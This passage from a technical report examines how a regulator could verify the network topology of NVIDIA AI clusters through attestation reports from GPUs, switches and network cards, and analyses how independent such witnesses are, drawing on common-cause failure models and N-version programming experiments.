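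The same idea would work well inside a GB300 rack if its devices produced the same fields. The rack has 1,296 GPU-switch pairs, so the reports should contain 2,592 entries. A single accurate switch report would reveal the number of GPUs. But the claims have no field for the speed or number of links between a GPU and a switch, and a regulator would need both to enforce a bandwidth limit.

There is little sign that NVIDIA has extended the check to newer racks. It supports Protected PCIe only on Hopper, and the switch-tray procedure for the GB200 covers firmware. Intel's guide to its own attestation service (2026) includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, which contains no switch identifiers. One possible reason is that newer systems need the check less. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware on Blackwell systems in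 confidential mode also encrypts NVLink traffic. A stray device on the fabric would therefore receive only encrypted data.

Encryption could also provide evidence of which GPUs were able to work together. GPUs that exchange encrypted data need to share keys, so each GPU, or whatever distributes the keys, could in principle sign a list of the GPUs that hold them. The list would leave out GPUs that were cabled together but didn't share keys. An operator could avoid the list by turning off confidential mode, unless the regulator required that mode.

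No version of the check goes beyond NVLink. Covering the scale-out fabric of the eight-rack GB300 installation would require 4,608 signed entries, one for each end of its 2,304 cables. It would also require evidence of which GPU uses which network card inside each tray, because a path between two racks starts and ends with the link between a GPU and its network card.

Most importantly, the comparison is between two NVIDIA devices. It protects the regulator from an operator who removes, swaps or hides GPUs. But if NVIDIA's firmware left some type of link out of the lists at both ends, the 64 entries would still match.

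### Checking reports without NVIDIA's service

To verify a report, an outsider needs a trusted copy of the root certificate, the reference values, and up-to-date information on which certificates NVIDIA has revoked. With these, any competent laboratory could do the check using ordinary cryptography. NVIDIA publishes open-source tools for the check that can run on the customer's own machine. Its online service provides reference values for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, and NVIDIA also includes the values for ConnectX cards with their firmware releases (NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*).

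Other companies often rely on NVIDIA to check GPU evidence. Intel's verifier, Intel Trust Authority, checks whether a customer's virtual machine is running in protected memory on a genuine Intel CPU. When the machine also uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel checks the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Intel then confirms that the reply has a valid NVIDIA signature and copies the result into its own signed answer. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel doesn't issue an answer.

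Intel's guide describes the two services as independent verifiers. They are separate, but each checks a different device, so no one checks the GPU a second time. A regulator who received the final answer would see Intel's signature on it and might reasonably assume that Intel had examined everything in it.

Since at least June 2026, Intel has also offered an optional local verifier, which checks GPU reports without sending them to NRAS. NVIDIA still supplies the reference values and revocation status that the verifier uses. Some third-party software relies more on NVIDIA. Sam's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced a library from Confident Security that uses its own code to collect reports from GPUs and NVLink switches, but sends them to NRAS for verification.

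Doing the calculation elsewhere is still worthwhile. NRAS could have a bug that passes reports it should reject, and a separate program might not have that bug. A regulator's own verifier would also keep the details of a national cluster off NVIDIA's servers, which some governments would insist on. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so 576 GPUs would take 72 requests. That is manageable, but a regulator who wanted a map of the cluster would have to write software to join the results.

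The inputs are harder to replace. A regulator could save every set of reference values that NVIDIA publishes and compare its copies with those of other regulators, which would make it hard for NVIDIA to give one country different values unnoticed. Saved copies are less useful for revocation because the status has to be current. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificates expire in 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from a GPU. NVIDIA could make an uncompromised device fail everywhere by revoking its certificate, or let a device with a known problem keep passing by declining to revoke it. A regulator might want its own list of rejected devices for the second case.

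### What researchers have learned from outside

A matching hash does not show what the firmware does. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, which first appeared in 2025, is the most thorough public attempt to find out for GPUs. It is by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University.

NVIDIA had published overviews, patents and some of its driver code, but the GPU's firmware was closed. Gu and colleagues added code to the open parts of the driver to record messages going to and from the GPU, and compared what they found with the patents. From this they reconstructed the order in which the GPU's internal processors start, the keys that protect data moving between the CPU and the GPU, and the steps of an attestation. The GPU derives the key that signs its reports from a secret fixed in the chip during manufacturing and from measurements of its firmware, so different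 firmware should produce a different key.

They also found weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. For example, the driver and the GPU exchange commands through memory that the server's owner can access. The contents of the commands are encrypted, but much of the accompanying information isn't, and an attacker could reorder commands or make the GPU repeat or skip one.

Gu and colleagues could not answer some of their questions from outside NVIDIA. NVIDIA attributed attestation to one processor inside the GPU in a talk, and to another in its patents. They could not tell which was right, though they argue that it makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the protected boundary. They also could not assess the protection of data sent through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, because the relevant parts are closed.

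In another test, they made about 4.2 million reads across the 16-megabyte range of addresses that gives the server access to the GPU's control registers. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what most such registers do.

They tested one GPU at a time, which is the main limit for a question about topology. Their server held eight H100s but did not support the protected multi-GPU mode at the time, so they discuss that mode only in general terms. Their experiments did not cover the code that writes neighbor identifiers into GPU and switch reports.

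*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents another approach, which doesn't need the vendor's keys. A customer can run a program on a rented GPU to time how long each part of the chip takes to reach each region of memory. The pattern of delays depends on the chip's physical design. A B200, for instance, consists of two pieces of silicon, and a request that crosses from one to the other takes 30 clock cycles longer, about 15.5 billionths of a second.

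Alpay and Alpay's timing tests give an outsider a way to catch an operator who passes off one type of GPU as another, even if NVIDIA's certificates are wrong. Despite their paper's title, the topology they measure is mostly the layout inside a GPU. Similar tests between GPUs might show whether data traveled over NVLink or a slower network, but they would detect only the GPUs the operator made available.

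### Ways to rely less on NVIDIA's word

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 keep NVIDIA's certificate chain in one slot and let the customer install chains from other organizations in the remaining slots (NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*; NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*). The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware, has a specification for organizations that want to issue their own device certificates. Its contributors come from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom.

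A regulator could use a spare slot to certify each of the 576 ConnectX-8 cards in the eight-rack installation. Its inspectors would get a certificate request from each card, sign a certificate for the card's identity key, and install it in the slot. The regulator could then recognize those cards by its own certificate. If someone later used NVIDIA's keys to certify a fake card, it would fail the regulator's check because it would lack that certificate.

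The inspectors would need to be sure that a request came from the card in front of them and not from a program imitating it. To do that, they would have to rely on NVIDIA's certificate once, at the start, or physically control the card during the procedure. The slots are also meant for customers, so the regulator would need the operator's cooperation.

A second certificate doesn't change the firmware, so a card that omits a neighbor from its report will still omit it, whichever signature is used. A second certificate also can't be added where NVIDIA's control is greatest, because the roots of trust in the GB200's NVLink switch trays accept only NVIDIA's certificates.

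With an open root of trust, outsiders could read the design of the part that measures firmware and protects the keys. Caliptra is an open design that a chip company can build into its own processor, while OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip. The CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra, documents how an owner can install a certificate on a Caliptra device and use that certificate for attestation, so an open root of trust and a second certificate can work together.

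A separate chip would be easier to introduce than a new block inside a GPU or switch chip. Gu and colleagues note that some of NVIDIA's GPU boards already use a security controller from another company, Microchip, as an external root of trust. In principle, NVIDIA could put an OpenTitan chip in its place without redesigning the GPU. Outsiders would still need some assurance that the chip on the board matched the published design, which usually means destroying a few samples to inspect them.

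An open root of trust would help only modestly in verifying topology, because even a flawless one would put a valid signature on a false list of neighbors if the switch's firmware produced it.

Outside review of the firmware would address that weakness. The reviewers would get the source code, probably under a confidentiality agreement, and read the parts that detect links and write the list of neighbors. They would then build the firmware themselves and check that its hash matched the one NVIDIA publishes, because otherwise NVIDIA could show them one program and ship another. In remote attestation terms, the reviewers would become a second reference value provider, and a regulator could refuse any device whose firmware hash was not on the reviewers' list.

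The Open Compute Project already runs a program along these lines, called S.A.F.E. Approved security companies review a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short signed report that identifies the version they examined. The reviews look for general security flaws, so it would be unusual for them to check whether a switch lists all its neighbors correctly. But that check is narrow, and reviewers could also plug in cables and compare the switch's list with what they had connected.

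The amount of review work depends on the number of firmware versions, which is far smaller than the number of devices. The eight-rack installation has 1,484 devices in total, counting GPUs, NVLink switch chips, ConnectX-8 cards, DPUs and scale-out switches, but if each type runs a single version, there are only five main pieces of firmware to review. The same reviews would cover every other cluster running those versions. Updates are harder to handle, because NVIDIA may need to fix a security flaw within days, and a regulator would have to choose between accepting the new version before anyone had reviewed it and making operators keep the flawed one.

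A careful manufacturer could still hide a fault from reviewers, in the code or in the circuits that run it. But the fault would have to go undetected both when an expert read the code and in a test with real cables. At present, the firmware only has to match NVIDIA's own reference value to pass.

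## What makes two witnesses independent

A regulator who can't inspect a switch's firmware may still catch a false record by comparing it with a record from another device. The comparison is useful only if the other record is unlikely to contain the same error. Two witnesses are independent to the extent that learning one is wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. The idea comes from statistics, where events A and B are independent if the probability of A given B equals the probability of A alone (Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

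Suppose a network card and a switch each fail to record 10% of undeclared connections. If their failures are independent, the switch will record 90% of the connections that the card misses. If they run the same faulty code, the switch might record almost none of them. Each device misses 10% in both cases, so testing them separately can't reveal the difference.

Whether two witnesses are independent depends on whether their errors coincide. Agreement alone doesn't show dependence, since two accurate devices at either end of a cable will both report it. Two devices can also be independent for one type of error but not another. They might suffer random faults at unrelated times but both omit a link because the same company ordered it.

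### Five sources of dependence

Witnesses can share errors because of common ownership, signing keys, design and code, manufacturing, or limits on what they can observe.

Ownership matters because one company can give instructions to several engineering teams. If a government ordered a company that makes both network cards and switches to omit certain links from the devices' records, both sets of records would be wrong even if the teams shared no code. The operator could similarly influence both sets of records in its own cluster, because it physically controls every device there, whoever made it.

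Shared signing keys create a different risk. If cards and switches share a root key, a thief who copied it could make fakes of both that sign any list of neighbors.

Competing companies can share designs and code. An NVIDIA switch and another firm's switch can both run SONiC, an open-source operating system, and a bug in the part of SONiC that identifies neighbors could drop the same link from both switches' records. Switches from different brands can also contain the same chip.

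Two companies might also design their devices separately but use the same contractor's factory to build them. A dishonest employee there who replaced the security chip on one company's boards could do the same to the other's.

It is easy to overlook what a device can't observe, because the device may be working perfectly. In the GB300 design, a ConnectX-8 card and a leaf switch both record links in the network that carries traffic between GPUs. If the operator instead trains a model across two racks through the storage network, neither device will record it. Anyone using the two records to determine which GPUs can work together will then reach the wrong answer, even though both records are accurate for the links they cover.

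Buying the card and the switch from separate companies removes the common owner and usually the common root key. The two devices may still share code or a factory, and using separate suppliers does not help reveal a link that neither device can detect.

### The chance that every witness misses

Suppose three witnesses each miss a false declaration 10% of the time, and the regulator investigates if any of them contradicts the operator. The operator escapes detection only if all three miss. If the witnesses are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

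Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have long dealt with the same problem in backup pumps and generators. They call it common-cause failure, which for topology witnesses means one fault, theft or order that makes several of them wrong at once. A simple way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each device's failures has a shared cause that disables every device, and that the rest are independent. If each of n witnesses fails with probability q, the chance that they all fail is approximately

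βq + ((1 − β)q)<sup>n</sup>

If 20% of failures are shared, the chance that all three witnesses miss is 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)<sup>3</sup>, or 2.05%. That is about 20 times the chance for independent witnesses.

| Witnesses | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 20% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Only a witness from outside the group can bring the chance that every witness misses below 2%, because further witnesses from the same source reduce only the independent part of that chance. If the regulator keeps two of the related witnesses and replaces the third with one that shares nothing with them, the chance that all three miss is 2.64% × 10%, or about 0.26%.

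The 20% is only an illustration, and real values are hard to find. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate shared failures in nuclear plants. Their method is more detailed than the beta-factor model because it estimates separately how often exactly two devices fail together, exactly three, and so on. In one set of estimates for pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failure events disable both pumps, which implies that roughly 2% of any one pump's failures are shared. If the same share applied to the witnesses, all three would miss about 0.3% of the time, still three times the figure for independent witnesses.

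The pump estimates also depend on the cause. Both pumps fail in about 1.5% of events caused by design problems (including manufacturing errors) and in about 3.5% of those caused by environmental conditions such as heat or debris.

The shared fraction could be much higher for network equipment than for pumps. Two pumps will rarely wear out on the same day, but two switches with identical firmware will tend to produce the same error in the same circumstances.

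Such estimates need a lot of data. Ma and colleagues' database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020, and they warn that the falling number is making estimates more difficult. There appears to be no comparable record of switches and network cards misreporting a topology, so any value of β for an AI cluster is currently a guess.

A larger problem is that the model treats failures as accidents. An operator who wants to hide a connection will look for a method that every witness misses. If the operator finds one, it will work nearly every time, however rarely the witnesses fail together by chance. The calculated figures are therefore more useful for comparing sets of witnesses than for predicting how often a determined operator would succeed.

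### How much agreement is worth

Dependence also affects how much confidence a regulator should gain when several witnesses confirm a declaration. Suppose a witness confirms a true declaration 99% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A confirmation is then 9.9 times as likely if the declaration is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the regulator should multiply its odds that the declaration is true by this likelihood ratio.

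If the regulator starts with even odds, one report raises them to 9.9 to 1, a probability of 91%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 9.9 × 9.9 × 9.9, or about 970, for a probability of 99.9%. Three copies of one report multiply the odds by only 9.9, because the copies would have matched the original whether or not it was right. An operator could submit such copies without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by sending the fabric manager's map, a spreadsheet exported from the map, and an auditor's summary of the spreadsheet.

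Most sets of witnesses will fall between these cases. If three witnesses share 20% of their misses and raise false alarms independently, they will all confirm a true topology 97% of the time and a false one 2.05% of the time. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the declared topology is true by about 47. A fourth witness would raise this only to 48. A fifth would lower it slightly, because it would add another chance of a false alarm about a true declaration.

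The difference matters most when the regulator already has reason to be suspicious. If it starts out 10% confident that a declaration is true, three independent confirmations should raise its confidence to about 99%. The three partly dependent ones should raise it only to 84%, so a regulator that mistook them for independent would be far too confident.

### An experiment with independently written programs

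Treating devices as independent because their firmware was written separately assumes that they are likely to have separate bugs. Supporters of N-version programming made a similar assumption. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the result that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

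Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption. They had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, each write a program for a simple antimissile system. The program had to check simulated radar reflections against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

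Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of another program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed.

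Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Programs written at distant universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs overall, or 0.09% of those tested. Knowing that the Virginia program failed on a particular input therefore raises the probability that the Irvine program also failed on it from 0.09% to 100%.

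Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a slightly different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Students could share such mistakes without copying each other because many of them found the same parts of the problem difficult.

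### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also argued that the program was too small and the testing inadequate. In their own study, which produced six programs in six programming languages, there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

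In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs, and in their own programs, apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code sometimes did. They also pointed out that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, which did not suggest careless work.

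The best evidence in the reply comes from another experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had followed a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the programs' failures were again not independent.

The critics were right that the task was small. The students' programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They never concluded that multiple versions were useless. By their figures, groups of three programs that voted failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. But the individual failure counts imply that groups of independent programs would have failed on only roughly 0.0001%. A regulator might likewise gain a good deal from separately written firmware, but much less than multiplying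 the error rates would suggest.

### Repeating the experiment with AI

AI can now write many versions of a program cheaply, so researchers have returned to the question of whether separately written versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests and ran them on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on 115 of those inputs, but this happened on 429.

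Using different programming languages did not stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

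Voting still helped. Groups of three failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs, but the worst groups failed on 419. That is also the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed within each of the three languages, so these are probably the same inputs. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, which is the kind of limit the beta-factor model predicts.

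Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions from at least two models achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent versions, compared with 27% when all three came from one model. No combination did better than the best model alone.

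These results suggest another way separate companies could share errors. Two firms might have different owners, engineers and signing keys but use the same AI model to write their firmware. Their code could look quite different and still contain the same misunderstanding. Neither study tested network firmware, so the size of this effect is unknown. A regulator could still reasonably ask vendors which coding tools they use.

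### Testing for dependence

A regulator could also measure dependence directly by setting up a small test cluster, connecting it in 1,000 ways that differ from the declared plan, and recording which cases each witness misses. If each witness misses 10% of the cases and their failures are independent, they should both miss about 10 of the same cases. If 20% of each witness's failures come from a shared cause, that number should rise to about 26, a large enough difference to detect.

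Testing whether two witnesses are independent becomes impractical when both are very reliable. Two independent witnesses that each miss one case in 10,000 would both miss the same case about once in 100 million tests. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

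These tests also cover only the tricks the engineers think of. They would be more informative if some engineers acted as a dishonest operator and searched for a connection that every witness misses.

### False alarms and disagreements

Extra witnesses also produce more false alarms to investigate. If each witness raises a false alarm 1% of the time and the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 3%. A regulator that checks 200 clusters every month would have to investigate false alarms in about 24 checks a year with one witness and 71 with three. Many could have innocent causes, such as a technician moving a cable between two reports. Dependence between witnesses would lower the number of checks to investigate a little, because witnesses that raise false alarms for the same reason tend to raise them in the same checks.

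The regulator could reduce false alarms by investigating only when at least two of the three witnesses contradict the operator. If the witnesses were independent, false alarms would occur in only 0.03% of checks, but the chance of missing a false declaration would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%. If the witnesses shared 20% of their failures, that chance would rise from about 2% to 3.8%.

When two witnesses disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong. If a card's record lists a link to a switch but the switch's record does not list the card, either device could be at fault. At the error rates in the earlier example, two independent witnesses would disagree about 18% of the time when a declaration is false and 2% of the time when it is true. But if only one declaration in 100 is false, a disagreement raises the chance that this one is false to only about 8%, so most disagreements would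 still involve honest operators.

A majority among three witnesses can be of little help to a regulator. Witnesses contradict false declarations 90% of the time and true ones only 1% of the time, so each confirmation multiplies the odds that a declaration is true by 9.9, and each contradiction divides them by 90. If two independent witnesses confirm a declaration and one contradicts it, the odds are multiplied by about 1.1, which leaves the regulator almost where it started. If the two that agree always make the same errors, their agreement counts as one confirmation, and the odds fall to about a ninth of their starting value.

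Some systems can respond to a disagreement between two programs without determining which is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed.

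A regulator has no equally simple safe response. Shutting down a large cluster over every disagreement would be very expensive, but ignoring disagreements would defeat the purpose of having several witnesses. An inspection is a reasonable compromise, and it would be much cheaper if the records showed exactly which ports were in dispute, because the inspector could go straight to one cable.

Comparing records from different companies also requires a common definition of a connection. Knight and Leveson faced a similar problem and gave every student the same function for comparing numbers, because rounding differences in an earlier experiment had made correct programs appear to disagree. In the AI version of the experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some failures to the way this function interacted with an ambiguity in the specification.

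For a cluster, the standard would have to specify whether a device should list a cable that is plugged in but switched off. If this were unclear, companies might interpret it differently and cause false alarms. If the standard excluded such cables, every compliant witness would omit them, and an operator could leave them in place and turn them on between checks.

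## When witnesses from one vendor fail together

A regulator can check an NVIDIA GPU's report against one from an NVIDIA switch to catch an operator who is lying. This check is weaker when the problem lies with NVIDIA, because the switch will often have the same problem as the GPU.

The table covers five cases and assumes two features that NVIDIA doesn't appear to offer yet. The first extends the neighbor check on NVIDIA's Hopper servers to newer clusters, so that every GPU signs a list of the switch chips it connects to, and every switch signs a list of its GPUs or network cards. The second has the BlueField-3 DPU sign a record of the traffic passing through it.

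| Case | What an NVIDIA switch adds | What an NVIDIA DPU adds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator lies and NVIDIA is honest | A lot: it lists chips or cards that the operator left out | Some: it records traffic that leaves a tray over the storage network |
| NVIDIA's firmware has a flaw | Something, if the switch doesn't share the flaw | Something, since it is less likely to share the flaw, but it records different links |
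| A thief has NVIDIA's signing keys | Something, if the thief lacks the switch's keys | Something, if the thief lacks the DPU's keys |
| A government compels NVIDIA | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| NVIDIA overlooks a customer's breach | A lot, if the regulator checks the signed reports itself | Some, on the same condition |

### A dishonest operator

Suppose an operator has a full GB300 rack but declares only 36 of its 72 GPUs. The reports from those 36 would look normal, because a GPU's report lists only switches, but a report from any one of the rack's 18 NVLink switch chips would list all 72 GPUs. The operator would have to falsify or withhold all 18 switch reports, and it couldn't deny that the switches exist, because the GPU reports list them.

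The mixed clusters that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are harder to check. Some of the chips in them don't follow the reporting protocol. These might be old GPUs, another company's chips, or GPUs that the operator has altered. They sign nothing, and the compliant GPUs have no record of them. But if they share the scale-out fabric, each of their network cards needs a switch port. In the eight-rack installation, the switches might list 640 cards when the operator has declared 576. The other 64 could belong to storage servers or to servers full of undeclared chips. An inspector would have to open those servers to find out, which is still a much smaller job than searching the whole data center.

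Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors verify the location and owner of random samples of AI chips, from manufacture to destruction. This would make it hard to collect thousands of unreported chips, though it wouldn't show how an operator had connected its chips.

The DPU would help if the operator joined two racks through the storage network, which the GPU network's switches don't cover. Heavy, regular traffic between trays that supposedly belong to separate clusters would need an explanation. That traffic would be weaker evidence than a list of neighbors, because saving a large model to storage also moves terabytes of data.

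All of this relies on the signatures being sound. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestation evidence, and Intel and AMD have responded that their protections do not cover such physical attacks. A cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards can reasonably accept that limit, but a regulator mainly suspects the data center's owner, who has physical access. A second device makes forgery harder for the operator, because forged GPU reports would also have to agree with reports from genuine switches.

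### A flaw in NVIDIA's firmware or hardware

An honest vendor can still make a mistake that affects every device it sells. Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features mixed at best, and list NVIDIA, Apple and others as companies whose secure boot has failed. In 2018, for example, researchers disclosed a flaw in the startup code of NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which Nintendo used in its Switch game console. The code was in permanent memory, so NVIDIA could correct it only in new chips. Tegra chips are not data-center GPUs, but any chip with unchangeable startup code could have the same problem.

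The more a GPU and an NVLink switch have in common, the more likely it is that a flaw in the GPU would also affect the switch. Both contain NVIDIA's link technology. If NVIDIA used the same code in both to list active links, a bug that skipped links in a power-saving state would omit the same links from both lists, and the lists would still match. NVIDIA doesn't publish how much code its GPUs and NVLink switches share.

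ConnectX cards, BlueField DPUs and InfiniBand switches are less likely to share a GPU's bugs, because those product lines began at Mellanox, with separate engineers. But they don't record NVLink connections, so within a rack, the devices that can check a GPU's list of links are the ones most likely to contain the same code as the GPU. In the scale-out fabric, the NVIDIA cards and switches at either end of a cable both come from Mellanox product lines, so they may also share code with each other.

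If someone discovers a hardware flaw, switches used as witnesses would probably be cheaper to replace than AI chips. Baker and colleagues point out that fixing a hardware flaw in AI chips could mean replacing them. At $30,000 each, replacing the nearly 4 million data-center GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion. A GB300 rack has 72 GPUs but only 18 NVLink switch chips, so there would be fewer switches to replace. However, switches are also fast, complex chips, and Baker and colleagues extend their doubts about AI chips to other high-performance chips in the same cluster.

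### Stolen signing keys

NVIDIA has lost signing keys before, when a hacking group called LAPSUS$ stole files from the company in early 2022 and published some of them. The published files included two code-signing certificates, which are used to show that a program comes from NVIDIA. Days later, security researchers found malware carrying NVIDIA's signature, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Both certificates had expired, but Windows accepts some expired certificates and would still load the malware.

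The security company Sophos later described one of the leaked certificates as revoked. It also explained that revocation is limited as a remedy because it happens only after someone notices the malware and alerts Microsoft.

These certificates were for Windows software and couldn't sign a GPU's attestation report. Nothing public suggests that the thieves also took the keys behind NVIDIA's device identities. But the theft shows that a regulator should ask how quickly anyone would notice if those keys were stolen, and what would happen next. A stolen key could remain useful until NVIDIA revoked the certificates that depend on it, because some of them effectively never expire. Revoking a factory's certificate would also make every genuine device that the factory had certified fail attestation, and NVIDIA might hesitate to do that to its customers.

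The damage would depend on which stolen key the operator had. With a key that certifies device identities, the operator could invent a switch and have it report any neighbors the operator chose. With a firmware-signing key, the operator could make a genuine switch run altered firmware, but attestation should then produce a fingerprint that isn't on the published list. To get around that check, the operator would need something more, such as the key that signs the reference values.

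A second NVIDIA device helps if the thief can't imitate it too. An operator who could fake only GPUs would still have to explain why the genuine switches listed 72 GPUs. The switches would no longer help if they shared a root certificate with the GPUs and the thief had its key. Even then, a regulator's own certificates in the ConnectX cards would expose fake cards.

### A government that compels NVIDIA

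A government could order NVIDIA to certify false devices, ship altered firmware to a particular customer, or build a hidden function into a chip. The United States has a partial precedent from 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers in a mass shooting. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to do this.

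China has raised the same worry about NVIDIA. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The H20 is a slower GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to the location tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act, then a new bill (Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*).

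NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's notice and explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA later argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that GPUs should not have such controls.

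The Chinese regulator does not appear to have published any evidence of a back door since. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Later in 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, so that they can respond to audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The tool covers over 100,000 GPUs so far, a small fraction of those in use.

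NVIDIA announces Fleet Intelligence openly and the customer knows it is there, so it isn't a back door, and it doesn't support China's claim about the H20. But 16 months after NVIDIA was asked whether its chips could report their location to the US government, it was requiring some foreign customers to have a tool for that purpose. A Chinese regulator could reasonably expect what NVIDIA's equipment reports to keep depending on what the US government wants.

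Adding an NVIDIA switch would do little to reassure that regulator, because one order could cover both the GPUs and the switches, and the switch would be another place to hide a back door. The main benefit is that falsifying both products would involve more people, which would make the order somewhat harder to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs and staff interviews as separate ways to verify compliance, and note that their value depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

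### Looking for a hardware back door

Comparing firmware with reviewed source code would not reveal a circuit that secretly dropped one port from a switch's list. Baker and colleagues discuss how a state might look for such a circuit in equipment whose designers and manufacturers it doesn't trust. The supplier would disclose the chip's design in a hardware description language, and inspectors would scan the chip to check that its physical layout matched. They would also have to examine the disclosed design, since it could itself contain a back door.

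Baker and colleagues list the matching step as an open research problem. It is difficult partly because each GPU in a GB300 rack has 208 billion transistors. Matching would also require NVIDIA to show its most valuable designs to a foreign government. Baker and colleagues expect the job to be more manageable for simple, purpose-built monitoring devices, which inspectors could scan before taking a random sample apart.

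Sampling works well against a back door in every chip of a given design, because inspectors who know how to recognize it need only one chip, but it works badly against a single altered device. If one of the 44 scale-out switches in the eight-rack installation had a hidden circuit, inspectors who destroyed ten at random would have only a 23% chance of picking it.

### NVIDIA's interest in its customers

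NVIDIA might also learn of or suspect a breach and have commercial reasons not to pursue it. It earns money from the operators it would vouch for and has invested in some of them, including the cloud company CoreWeave.

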